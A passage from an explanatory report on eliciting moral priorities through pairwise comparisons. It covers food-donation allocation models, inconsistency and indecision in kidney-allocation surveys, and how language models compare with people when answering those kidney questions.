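The ranking is B, A, C, D, so B gets the food. A majority still prefers A to B, but B has no last places and A has one.

The result can depend on which options are available. D came last, but if it closes, the same voters give A, B and C three points each, so those three now tie.

An option's Borda score equals the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, so the percentages in the kidney table are rescaled Borda scores. When everyone judges every pair, as in that survey, Bradley–Terry weights always rank the options in the same order as Borda scores. The two projects differ mainly in that Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of weights, while Lee and colleagues kept a model of each person.

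PreferenceNet's group labels preserve even less information. In the food example, each charity takes part in nine comparisons. A wins five and B six, so both would be "acceptable". C wins four and D three, so both would be "not acceptable". The labels don't show that B did better than A, or that C was someone's first choice.

Keeping the models separate also lets a community decide how much each person's opinion should count. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the organisation's staff 46% of the votes, the charities 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member's model has more than eight times the influence of each donor's. This gives the organisation that runs the service a lot of power, but nearly all the participants ranked its staff highest because the staff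 knew the whole operation.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Most participants attended several sessions of an hour or more, while the median respondent to PreferenceNet's comparison survey finished in seven minutes.

### What happened to the food

Lee and colleagues tested the combined models on records of 1,760 donations from 2018, comparing the program's choices with the dispatchers':

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
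|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per charity (0 is equal, 100 is one charity getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the charity's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation on old records, the program spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas without lengthening the journeys. The evenness is weak evidence that the learned priorities had an effect, because choosing charities at random lowered the Gini index further, to 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice would have matched the mix of areas where the charities were located. The simulation couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the journeys or whether the charities could have used the food.

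The program shows a dispatcher its top 12 charities, with each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Participants valued this because a person may know things that the program doesn't take into account, such as which charity likes to bake peach pies.

All the participants said the organisation's openness and concern for fairness increased their trust in it or in the program. Some also became more sympathetic to the dispatchers after trying to make the choices themselves. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. The participants were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and there was no comparison group, so people who merely hear about the program may not trust it as much. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but learned that the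 volunteers' models varied widely.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Both projects assume that a person's answers express a lasting view. The repeated kidney questions described near the start of this report support that assumption for clear-cut pairs, but less so for controversial ones. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, only 5 of 52 people answered each of the six repeated questions the same way every time.

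Neither accidental selections nor haste seems to explain the changes. A message asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when a model of their other choices rated the two patients as nearly equal.

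Priorities are hard to learn from pairwise choices because close calls reveal the most about where a person's preference switches, but people answer them least reliably. Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair only once. Random inconsistencies should mostly average out across their 289 participants, but a model of one person, as in WeBuildAI, can't average across people.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models made the same prediction for all possible pairs of patients:

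| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% |
| Two different people | 73% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who never changes their rule | 89% |

Even the simulated person's models disagree on 11% of pairs, because one session has too few answers to determine the rule. So only about 9 percentage points of the 20% disagreement between a real person's sessions need another explanation, such as a change of mind. The table also understates how distinctive people are, because each model in the middle row used all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise than the single-session models in the top row.

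### What a simple model leaves out

A model can also be wrong because people don't decide by adding up weights. Suppose someone always chooses the younger patient if the ages differ by ten years or more, and otherwise chooses whoever has waited longer. A model with one weight per year of age and one per year of waiting can't reproduce that threshold.

Interviews can reveal people's decision rules. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation choices. Participants weighted the same attributes differently and used shortcuts to simplify their decisions. Some changed their minds, and some were unsure of their answers because they wanted more information.

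A forced choice between "patient A" and "patient B" hides this lack of confidence because it records any indecision as a preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses these interviews and reports that 18 of 20 participants showed signs of indecision, 8 of them on at least two of three questions. It distinguishes indifference, where either answer would be fine, from conflict, where a person is torn. A designer has room to compromise where people are indifferent, whereas conflict indicates that the choice is morally difficult.

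### Letting people flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They asked two groups the same 15 kidney questions. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin:

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick a patient | 83% | 17% | – |
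| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If people flipped a coin only when they saw no difference between the patients, the coin flips should split equally when people have to choose. The more popular patient would then get 77% of the forced choices, but the observed share was 83%. Ignoring the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. The results fit if about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people may lean towards one patient but think the difference shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues report that both gaps from 83% are statistically significant, although their test treats all of a person's answers as independent, which overstates the certainty.

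They give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A program trained on the forced choices would learn a strong preference for the lighter drinker and give that patient the kidney every time. Most people apparently want the two patients to have equal chances, which is close to what individual fairness requires for similar people.

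People also flip coins for different reasons. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of each of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. The best explanation for 29 of them was that they were undecided when two patients were close, and for 22 it was that both patients seemed highly deserving. A flexible neural network fitted another 30 best, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but no explanation came close to covering everyone.

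A kidney exchange could use such answers by drawing lots when most people would prefer a coin flip. Freedman and colleagues' survey did not offer a coin flip as an option, so their program always favours the patient with the higher weight, however small the difference.

### Language models and the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put many of these questions to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models agreed with the majority of people on most questions where the patients differed only in age or drinking. They agreed with the majority less reliably on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

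The models differed more from people when they had to weigh one attribute against another. Their rankings matched the public's for the top two and bottom two of Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, but often not for the four in between. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so they put a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer ahead of a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has no other major health problem. The public ranked the 70-year-old higher. Other models always favoured the lighter drinker. On Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time spent waiting.

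The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while eight models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues see this as a failure to represent moral disagreement. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses answers from many people but repeated answers from one model. A single person is also fairly consistent, and participants in Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study gave their usual answer 96% of the time. Each language model therefore behaves much like one person with settled views. As with the pirates' shares, this becomes a problem if one model is used in place of a whole panel.

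The models' lack of indecision is harder to justify. When given the option to flip a coin, most models almost never used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues tried other wordings, such as "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely declined to choose.

Training on human choices improved the models' predictions, as it sometimes did with the pirates' treasure. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on new questions answered by the same people. When people had to pick a patient, training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree did about as well, at 78%, and is much easier to inspect. When people could also choose to flip a coin, Qwen's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

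The trained models chose coin flips, but mostly on the wrong questions. The person had picked a patient in more than 60% of the cases where the models chose a coin flip, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted one.
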